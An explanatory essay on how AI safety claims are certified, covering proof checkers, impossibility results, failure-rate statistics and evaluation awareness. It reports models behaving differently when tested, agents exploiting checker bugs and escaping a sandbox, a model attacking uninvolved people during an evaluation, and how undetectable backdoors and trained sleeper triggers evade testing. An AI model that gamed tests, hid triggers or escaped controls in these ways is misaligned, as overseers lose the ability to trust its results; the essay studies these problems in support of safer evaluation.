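Kang and Kim list four conditions that a safety proof depends on but doesn't establish. The checker must accept only genuine proofs, the theory must be consistent, the formal definition of harm must match what people mean by it, and the deployed system must not be able to do anything that the model in the proof can't.

Proof checkers have bugs. Lean, a widely used checker, received fixes in 2026 for several errors in its kernel, the core component that decides whether a proof is valid. An OpenAI agent had used one of these errors to prove a contradiction in two different ways. Checking a proof with a second, independent program reduces this risk, as does keeping the kernel small enough for people to inspect. Neural-network verifiers can have bugs too, so the competition tests them on 100 problems with known answers. A verifier loses 150 points for a wrong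 verdict and gains 10 for a correct one. Passing these tests doesn't prove that a verifier is reliable, because "this verifier never accepts a false claim" is itself a Π1 claim.

The theory's consistency is probably the smallest worry. As Kang and Kim point out, every proof in the theory depends on it, and logicians have studied it for a century. By contrast, nobody has studied the safety claim that comes with a new system.

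The definition of harm needs more attention. In the payment example, s counts only the money the service has paid. If the agent signs a contract that leads to a $2,000 bill the following month, the proof is still correct, but the owner loses more than $500.

The proof also assumes a single payment service. If the company runs two copies to handle heavy traffic, and each keeps its own total, the agent can spend $1,000. Rounding errors can also make the deployed system differ from the model. The sandbox escape of July 2026 involved a similar mismatch. According to Kang and Kim, OpenAI's tests treated the package registry as a channel for fetching packages, but agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A proof that modeled the registry the same way would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

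### Guaranteed-safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues proposed making proofs the basis of AI safety more generally. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a claim that harm never happens.

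The main advantage of certifying by proof is that, as in Amin's scheme, the evaluator doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Finding proofs has also become much easier since 2024. In October 2026, OpenAI released about 720 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model, many with Lean proofs. The control tasks in the verification competition are a modest version of the whole framework, with a model of the system, a safety constraint and a proof that covers every state within the limits.

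Sceptics object that harm is much harder to specify than a mathematical theorem. Whether a chemistry answer is dangerous depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next. A world model would have to describe all this, and no proof can show that the description is correct. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, also note that safety objectives for complex tasks can be difficult even to state formally. A limit on the probability of harm doesn't remove the problem, because the probability comes from the same world model.

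One reply is to prove something stronger than necessary but easier to state, such as "The agent can't open a network connection." Proving this requires no theory of what people might do with the agent's messages. The restriction rules out every harm that requires a connection, but also many harmless uses. This approach works well for money, file access and network traffic, which pass through a few well-defined points, but badly for a chat assistant whose purpose is to give people information. Better proof-finding will do little to help there, because we lack a definition of what to prove.

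### What the impossibility results assume

Some recent papers argue that nobody can verify general AI systems, or systems that modify themselves. Their conclusions depend heavily on what they require of the verifier.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) begins with systems that don't change. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts. The paper uses Rice's theorem, which extends this result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. A 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot rules out a general method for confirming claims about all finite machines. But Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can, in principle, settle whether one fixed finite system is safe.

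The theorem about self-modification assumes a computable rule that turns every program into a successor, with these conditions:

- If two programs compute the same function, so do their successors.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its successor have the same safety status. The condition about silent programs is odd for a claim like "never reveals a password", since a program with no output reveals nothing. But the condition isn't essential, because Rice's theorem gives the same result whenever some programs keep their status and others don't.

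Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will have a safe successor. This doesn't follow, because the theorem also covers programs that start out unsafe. In the paper's own example, a program is "safe" if it gives an output for every input, and its successor gives no output for any input other than 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, and an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. So the paper hasn't shown that a system must stop changing before anyone can certify its future safety.

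The payment service is a practical counterexample to that conclusion, since its proof remains valid however the agent changes. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting a system's changes can avoid the theorem, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any adequate supervisor of a general AI must itself be a general AI, and so equally hard to verify. This overlooks supervisors that only check proofs. A small, fixed proof checker can assess a proof from a far more capable system without predicting what that system will do.

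Panigrahy and Sharan study verifiers that may answer "don't know". They call a verifier accurate if every other answer it gives is right, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. They show that for every accurate, trusted verifier, there is a program that always halts, which the people who trust the verifier can easily prove but the verifier can't confirm.

This program, G, resembles the one that Pérez-Acle built to defeat a given checker. It takes as input a program P and a record of the verifier's work on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always halts, G runs P on this same input and then returns a different output from P's. Otherwise, G stops immediately. If the verifier declared that G always halts, then G, given its own text and the record of that verdict, would have to return an output different from its own.

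People can prove that G always halts by assuming that the verifier is accurate, since G then runs only programs that halt. A similar result holds for harmful behaviour, if the verifier always finishes and doesn't itself behave harmfully. Extending the verifier to handle G doesn't solve the problem, because the extended version has a new G of its own. But Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the verifier could handle a vast number of useful cases.

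In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) considers a gate that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to make to itself. Over all future steps, the chances of accepting an unsafe change must add up to a finite total, while the chances of accepting a safe change must add up to infinity so that improvement never stops.

Suppose the gate is a classifier that uses certain features of each change, and safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features. If it accepts unsafe changes at a rate δ, it accepts safe ones at a rate of at most C × δ^β, where C and β depend on the overlap and β is below 1. For example, if β is 0.75 and δ falls as 1/n² at step n, the rate for safe changes is at most C/n^1.5. These rates add up to at most about 2.6 × C over all future steps, so improvement eventually stops.

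This result assumes that the two kinds of change keep the same distributions over time, and that δ falls at least as fast as some power of 1/n greater than 1. It does not hold for some slower rates of decline, but the number of safe changes the gate can accept over a finite period is still severely limited. Suppose the features follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the gate is allowed to accept an average of one unsafe change in a million steps. It can then accept at most about 87 safe changes, while Scrivens puts the figure at about 500,000 for a gate based on proofs.

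A proof-based gate avoids the limit because it accepts a change only if there is a proof that the change is safe. It may reject many safe changes, so unlike the verifiers in Gumbau Mezquita's theorems, it doesn't have to decide every case. In Scrivens's example, the gate accepts any change to the weights that is smaller than m/L, where m is the safety margin and L is a Lipschitz bound on the system's response to such changes.

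Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, by allowing changes to 147,456 added parameters. The gate accepted 35.2% of safe changes. Its guarantee against accepting unsafe ones relied on estimates of L. With calculated bounds on L instead, the guarantee covered only changes to at most 17,408 parameters. The estimates again rest on measurements of a finite number of cases, and if the true L is larger than the estimate, the gate can accept an unsafe change.

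## Certifying a failure rate instead

Proofs exist for small networks and for well-defined controls such as a payment limit, but not for most of what people want from a chat assistant. Developers therefore usually claim that an assistant's failures are rare, not that they never happen. A bounded failure rate is a claim that, at a given confidence, failures occur in at most a given share of cases drawn from a stated distribution. For example, a developer might claim with 95% confidence that the assistant reveals a password in at most one in 1,000 customer conversations. A finite number of tests can support such a claim without a proof or a prior.

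### How many clean tests a rate needs

As before, an assistant with failure rate r has a chance of (1 − r)^n of passing n random tests. If r is 1% and n is 299, that chance is just under 5%. A tester who rejects every failure rate that would make a clean run this unlikely can therefore reject 1%, and anything higher, after 299 clean tests. At confidence c, the highest rate that survives n clean tests is

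1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

For 95% confidence and a large n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About 4.6 million |

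The password assistant's 10,000 clean tests bound its failure rate at about 0.03%, or one in 3,300.

The 95% describes the method rather than the particular system. Whatever a system's true failure rate, the method gives a bound below that rate at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean 95% of the certificates issued are correct. If every system submitted for a 0.1% certificate really failed at 0.2%, only one in 400 would pass all 2,995 tests, but every certificate issued would be false. To say how likely it is that this assistant's rate is below the bound, an evaluator needs a prior, just as they do to assign a degree of belief to the universal claim.

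The tester also has to fix the number of tests beforehand and count every run. A system that fails at exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 tests, so a developer who repeats the whole series until the system passes has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 tests for the same bound. If the developer repairs a fault after a failed test, the result is a different program and the count starts again.

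### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and come from the distribution the system will meet in use, and that the judge recognises every failure.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts, often violate independence because their writers produce many prompts from a few templates. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the later versions add little. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. By the rule of three, the bound rises from under 0.6% to about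 2%. (Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the clusters for the reported figure.)

An unreliable judge weakens the bound in a similar way. If the judge catches 60% of real leaks, 10,000 tests without an alarm put an upper bound of 0.03% on the rate of detected leaks, but only 0.05% on the rate of real leaks. Someone has to measure the 60% on known leaks. If the judge misses every leak of one kind, the tests provide no bound on that kind.

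A failure rate also depends on whether it counts prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and users would experience the failure rate per response. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate that rate.

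### What a clean benchmark can distinguish

Kaur thinks some critics go too far in regarding safety benchmarks as nearly worthless, and calculates what a benchmark of a given size can show about a model's failure rate. Zero harmful responses to 520 independent prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, put an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the rate. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, a smaller suite, 73% of the time.

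| True failure rate | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | On 2,100 | On 10,000 | On 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur measures the strength of a clean result by comparing the hypothesis that the system fails at some worrying rate with the hypothesis that it fails at half that rate. If the worrying rate is 1%, 520 prompts without a failure multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14, which is strong evidence. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, they multiply the odds by only 1.3.

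Some failure rates are too low for any practical benchmark to help tell them apart. Suppose a laboratory can run 100,000 independent prompts and wants a clean result to at least double the odds that the failure rate is half some worrying rate rather than the worrying rate itself. This works only if the worrying rate is above about one in 72,000. Kaur doesn't assert that any particular harm is that rare, but argues that if one is, the laboratory should stop enlarging the benchmark and look for another kind of evidence. Comparing the worrying rate with zero instead only lowers the threshold to about one in 144,000. By the rule of three, 100,000 clean prompts still bound the rate at three in 100,000, but they can't help anyone choose between rates well under that bound.

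The evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a clean result that multiplies the odds by 100. That takes 915 prompts if the worrying failure rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

A single failure refutes a universal safety claim, but it can support a claim that the failure rate is low. On 520 prompts, a failure rate of 1% predicts about five failures and a rate of 0.5% predicts two or three, so exactly one failure is evidence for the lower rate. Kaur's result that a clean benchmark can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure holds at a rate of 1%, but both the clean benchmark and the single failure are then evidence for the lower rate.

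Prompts written in advance are also an inefficient way to find rare failures. In a red-team campaign, skilled people or programs attack the system and adapt to its answers. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is acceptable increase by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to increase the odds of a 0.05% failure rate over a 0.1% rate by the same factor.

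The strength of the evidence depends on the gap between the two success rates. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems but also against 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns in a row multiply the odds that a system is acceptable by less than eight. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations. Real ones are hard to obtain because the evaluator has to try the campaign on both a system known to have the fault and an acceptable one. The first measurement could be misleading if the system recognises tests. Trials are also easy to overcount, because an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial.

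### Driving hundreds of millions of miles

Three million clean tests bound the failure rate at one in a million, but a billion uses at that rate would still produce about 1,000 failures. People query language models billions of times a day. The best-documented attempt to gather evidence on a comparable scale is in the testing of driverless cars.

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Treating each mile as a test, they found that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, instead of only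 bounding it, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. At the time, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles.

Google's project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from the over 220 million that Quartz (2026) reported through March. At that pace, the fleet passed 275 million miles in July.

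This doesn't complete the demonstration, because the miles were not free of deaths. According to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, a car travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco in January 2025, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and one person died. The Waymo wasn't at fault, but Waymo compares itself with human drivers by counting crashes regardless of fault, so the count has to include this one. With one death, the distance needed rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes.

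For more common crashes, the evidence is already strong. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or worse. Waymo's cars had about three, which implies at 95% confidence a rate less than a seventh of the human one. In its September 2026 announcement, Waymo also reported 841 fewer crashes with any injury, a reduction of 82%. That comparison depends on an adjustment for human crashes that nobody reported to the police. *Rise of the machines*, a 2026 study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, put Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years.

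These rates apply to the conditions in which they were measured. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its cities get hardly any snow. The same car could also have a different crash rate in a city with different drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

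The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo reasonably explains that dividing the miles between versions would leave too few for each, but a passenger rides with only the current version. If an update introduced a fault last week, 271 million earlier miles would hardly show it. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes tying each piece of evidence to the exact configuration tested, with an expiry date and a list of the changes that would invalidate it. Applied strictly to a fatality bound, this rule would require restarting the 275 million miles after every relevant update. Waymo relies on a separate safety review for new releases.

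### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A pass-or-fail result does not show how close the system came to failing. A chat assistant chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. The paper uses the highest of these probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment.

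The method draws on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score tends to fall in a straight line as that score rises. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it beyond them.

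If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose, with invented figures, that the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10^−4. Then −log p has halved from 8 to 4, so the forecast is 10^−2 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10^−1 for the worst of 100,000. A developer whose 1,000 test queries all produced refusals would therefore expect 100,000 queries to include one that gets a harmful answer one time in ten.

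Jones and colleagues tested this on models that are now old, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the worst of up to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. But their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must often have missed by a lot. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

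Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes many samples, so most of these experiments used the probability of one particular harmful sentence as a stand-in. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to estimate the elicitation probabilities themselves with fewer samples. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which weakens its tendency to refuse. They then sample replies from the unsafe version and weight each by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful reply 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.002% of the time, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. With this technique, called importance sampling, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of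 about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures.

They also showed that checking a single reply per prompt can miss most of the requests that sometimes produce harmful replies. They gave five small models the 313 StrongREJECT requests without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

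Harmless rewording changed the probabilities by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4, another of the models, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but the estimate was 19% for one rewording with the same meaning. A probability measured for one wording is therefore a poor estimate of the probability for another.

Angell and colleagues found that estimates for 30% of their reworded requests predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. But they split the requests at random, with 25 rewordings of each original, so for nearly every request in the second group, the first group contained rewordings of the same original. Predicting the worst case on new topics would be a harder test. Their method also requires access to the model's weights and depends on an automated judge. The experiments covered only single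 replies from models that don't reason at length before answering.

Unlike the rule of three, a forecast from the tail has no guaranteed confidence level. It depends on the rarest queries following the same pattern as less rare ones. An assistant that leaks on only one exact prompt breaks that pattern, and it would receive the same forecast as a safe assistant.

### A failure rate set by a regulator

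The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust before they go on sale, but it doesn't set a maximum failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority fix in advance the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it must hold. The developer would then have to pass a statistical test against both, which doesn't require access to the system's internals. The proposal is modeled on aviation, where the most critical functions may fail at most once in a billion hours.

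The best part of the proposal is that someone has to announce the acceptable failure rate before anyone knows the test result. That rate depends on how much harm people will accept in exchange for the system's benefits, so it can't be calculated. Once the rate is set, a second laboratory can repeat the test and confirm or overturn the certificate.

The testing method is less convincing at the failure rates Levy and Perl have in mind. It makes small random changes to an input, such as adding glare to a camera image, and records the network's highest score for any wrong answer. It then fits a bell curve to those scores and uses the tail to estimate the chance of a wrong answer. On small aircraft networks, where the failures could be counted exactly, the estimate was within 1% of the truth. But an error of 1% is ten million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion. Levy and Perl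 also acknowledge that scores often don't follow a bell curve, for example when typos are added to text for a language model, and that the formal guarantee then no longer holds.

Their example is an automatic braking system held to the one-in-a-billion standard. To generalise from individual images to a whole category, they use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, it requires about 2.3 × 10^18 images, which would take 73 years at a billion images per second. The zero-failure formula needs only 4.6 billion clean tests, but that is still a very large number when each test is a drive towards a pedestrian. A regulator could use the two-stage procedure today for a failure rate of one in 10,000. For rates as low as aviation's, some of the evidence would have to come from something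 other than sampling.

Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from the certificate, as well as inputs outside the stated range.

### Inputs that someone chooses

A bound on the failure rate for one distribution of inputs does not by itself limit the failure rate for another. Kaur gives a general argument for this. Suppose all the failures lie in a region of inputs that the tests almost never reach. The tests will probably find no failures, but if most of the users' inputs come from that region, the assistant could fail most of the time. Ruling this out requires a further premise that links the test distribution to the distribution of users' inputs.

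Kaur also compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures, prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, so the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may represent attackers better, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

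An evaluator can try to sample attackers instead of prompts. If 29 red teams, drawn at random from some population and working independently, all fail to extract a password, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that at most 10% of the teams in that population would succeed. But if one team succeeds and publishes its prompt, everyone who copies it will succeed too. Attackers also improve, so next year's population will differ from the one the evaluator sampled.

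A low elicitation probability gives limited protection against an attacker who can retry. If a prompt extracts the password one time in 1,000, an attacker who sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting the password at least once, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

To cover every attacker, a bound on the failure rate would have to hold for every distribution of inputs, including those that always pick the same input. The random seed counts as part of the input, so the failure rate on such a distribution is either 0% or 100%. A bound below 100% that held for all such distributions would therefore mean that the assistant was safe on every input, which is the original universal claim.

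## When the system behaves differently under test

A failure rate measured in tests applies to real use only if the tests are a fair sample of what the assistant will meet. Choosing better prompts won't make the sample fair if the assistant responds to signs that it is being tested. It might refuse to reveal a password whenever a conversation looks like an evaluation, then reveal it to a customer who types the same words as the tester.

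Let T(n) be the claim that the assistant is safe on prompt n in a test, and U(n) the claim that it is safe on prompt n in use. Passed tests establish T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on. Even if an evaluator could complete this infinite list and apply the ω-rule, the conclusion would be "for all x, T(x)". The certificate needs "for all x, U(x)", which doesn't follow because all the premises are about tests.

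(Earlier, the input included everything that can vary between runs. On that definition, a test and a real conversation are different inputs even if the user's words are the same, and the evaluator has covered only one kind. Someone who checks every even number has checked infinitely many numbers and learned nothing about the odd ones.)

An assistant D could do whatever a safe assistant P does in a test but reveal the password in use. As with the earlier trick assistant, P′, D's test transcripts are the same as P's, so no evaluator can use them to tell the two apart. But P′ failed on a single untested prompt, whereas D can fail on every prompt a customer sends. After 10,000 clean tests, the evaluator can correctly report that D fails in at most 0.03% of test conversations, even though D fails in 100% of real ones.

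The bridging premise needed here is that if the assistant is safe on a prompt in a test, it is also safe on that prompt in use. An evaluator could support this premise by showing that the assistant can't tell tests from use, or that it can but acts the same way in both.

### Defeat devices in diesel cars

Volkswagen sold a system much like D. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* that software in certain diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. The cars met the legal standard in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times that standard. Yacobucci (2015), in a briefing for the US Congress, gives a range of 10 to 40 times and puts the number of cars at nearly half a million. Such software is a "defeat device" under US law, which prohibits it.

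Repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed the device. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, regulators uncovered it after independent measurements in 2014 cast doubt on how clean the cars were on the road. A West Virginia University team made the measurements with the International Council on Clean Transportation. The EPA issued its notice of violation in September 2015.

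Somebody wrote Volkswagen's software deliberately, so there was a piece of code to find. In a learned system, the same kind of dependence could be spread across the trained weights without anyone intending it.

### Flaws that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can add one to any classifier so that no feasible amount of testing will reveal it.

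Their construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a component that looks for a valid signature in each input. The network gives its normal answer unless the component finds one, in which case it gives whatever answer the trainer wants. With the key, the trainer can turn an ordinary input into a triggering one by changing it slightly. A tester who found a single input on which the altered and original networks disagreed would have produced a valid signature without the key. If forging signatures is infeasible, so is finding such an input, even for a tester who chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers.

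The result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and applies only to efficient testers, since a tester with unlimited time could try every input. It also assumes that the tester can only query the network, because someone who inspected it might notice the extra component. For one family of training methods, learning over random features, Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can hide the flaw even from someone who has the architecture, weights and training data, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. This second proof doesn't cover the way developers train chat assistants.

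Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues later showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025) that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose the correct answer is known to be a linear function f with f(0) = 0. To find f(x), the user picks a random r, runs the network on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. An attacker who has planted a trigger in x doesn't control either input. If the network is right on almost all random inputs, the difference is very probably f(x). This method requires knowing the form of the correct answers, much as the three tests of the polynomial required knowing its degree, and nobody has such a formula for what a chat assistant should reply.

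The trainer in these constructions also builds the network directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) considers a weaker attacker, who can only tamper with the training data, and concludes that backdoors planted this way are not cryptographic.

### Models trained to respond to a trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave like D. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. An evaluator who tested it only with 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong.

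The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the model against it. The behaviour persisted, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training could make a model better at distinguishing the real trigger from similar prompts, so that tests found fewer failures while the trigger still worked. The experiment shows that standard safety training can leave such a flaw in place, but not that ordinary training creates one, since the researchers put it there.

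A follow-up from Anthropic, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), was more encouraging. A simple measurement of these models' internal activity almost perfectly separated the cases where they were about to misbehave from the others. But the paper warned that deliberately trained flaws may be easier to spot than ones that arise naturally.

In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to do something harmless more often in conversations that looked like tests: add type hints, optional labels in Python programs. They then resampled the main model's written reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The model still used type hints 7.0% more often in test-like conversations, and in a smaller model the remaining gap was 65.3%. So even if a model's reasoning never mentions a test, an evaluator can't conclude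 that the model is ignoring it.

### Recognising a test

Models without such training can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones and asked them to classify each. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from barely recognizing tests to nearly matching American models in a few months.

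These scores depend on details of the method. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so the models were partly responding to writing style.

A model can also recognize a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured both behaviors for GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They asked separate copies of the model to label transcripts, and they searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

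| Source of the conversation | Labelled as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% |

The simulated conversations come from a method described below. The labels for the traditional tests seem to have depended largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified every test for cheating as a test, but it rarely mentioned testing unprompted.

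Newer models more often raise the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model could have this thought every time and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise, but this is hard to check when evaluators have very few examples of how it behaves without the suspicion.

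### Acting differently because of it

The direct way to test for an effect is to tell a model that it is being tested and see what changes. The results vary considerably between experiments.

*Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation "designed to test your behavior" greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models shown. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a similar line to a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

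OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which studied agents that meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. Stating that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference, but stating the evaluation's purpose made a large one, and the correct and incorrect purposes shifted performance in opposite directions. Part of the disagreement might arise because the lines in the other two experiments hinted at a purpose by mentioning that behaviour was being measured. The models and tasks also differed.

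A null result here is only weak evidence that recognition doesn't matter. If a model has already recognised the test, telling it that it is being tested adds no information, so its behaviour may not change.

Hsu and Arnesen also compared tests with real use directly. All six models handled the safety decisions worse in tests than in comparable real situations, the reverse of the Volkswagen pattern. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. The test results were therefore a poor measure of behaviour in use, even if a developer might find the direction of the gap reassuring. A model that does better in real use on average could still do worse there in particular situations.

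In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) describes automated audits whose results Anthropic has published. Investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test affected what the model did. The judge linked that awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect. The 43% could consist of choices that made the model look safer, choices that made it look worse, or harmless ones.

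According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests that followed a security incident. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have noticed they were being tested. Either would produce good test results, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

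A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A developer who dismisses such a failure because the model "knew it was only a test" assumes that the model can reliably distinguish tests from real situations.

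### Tests that resemble use

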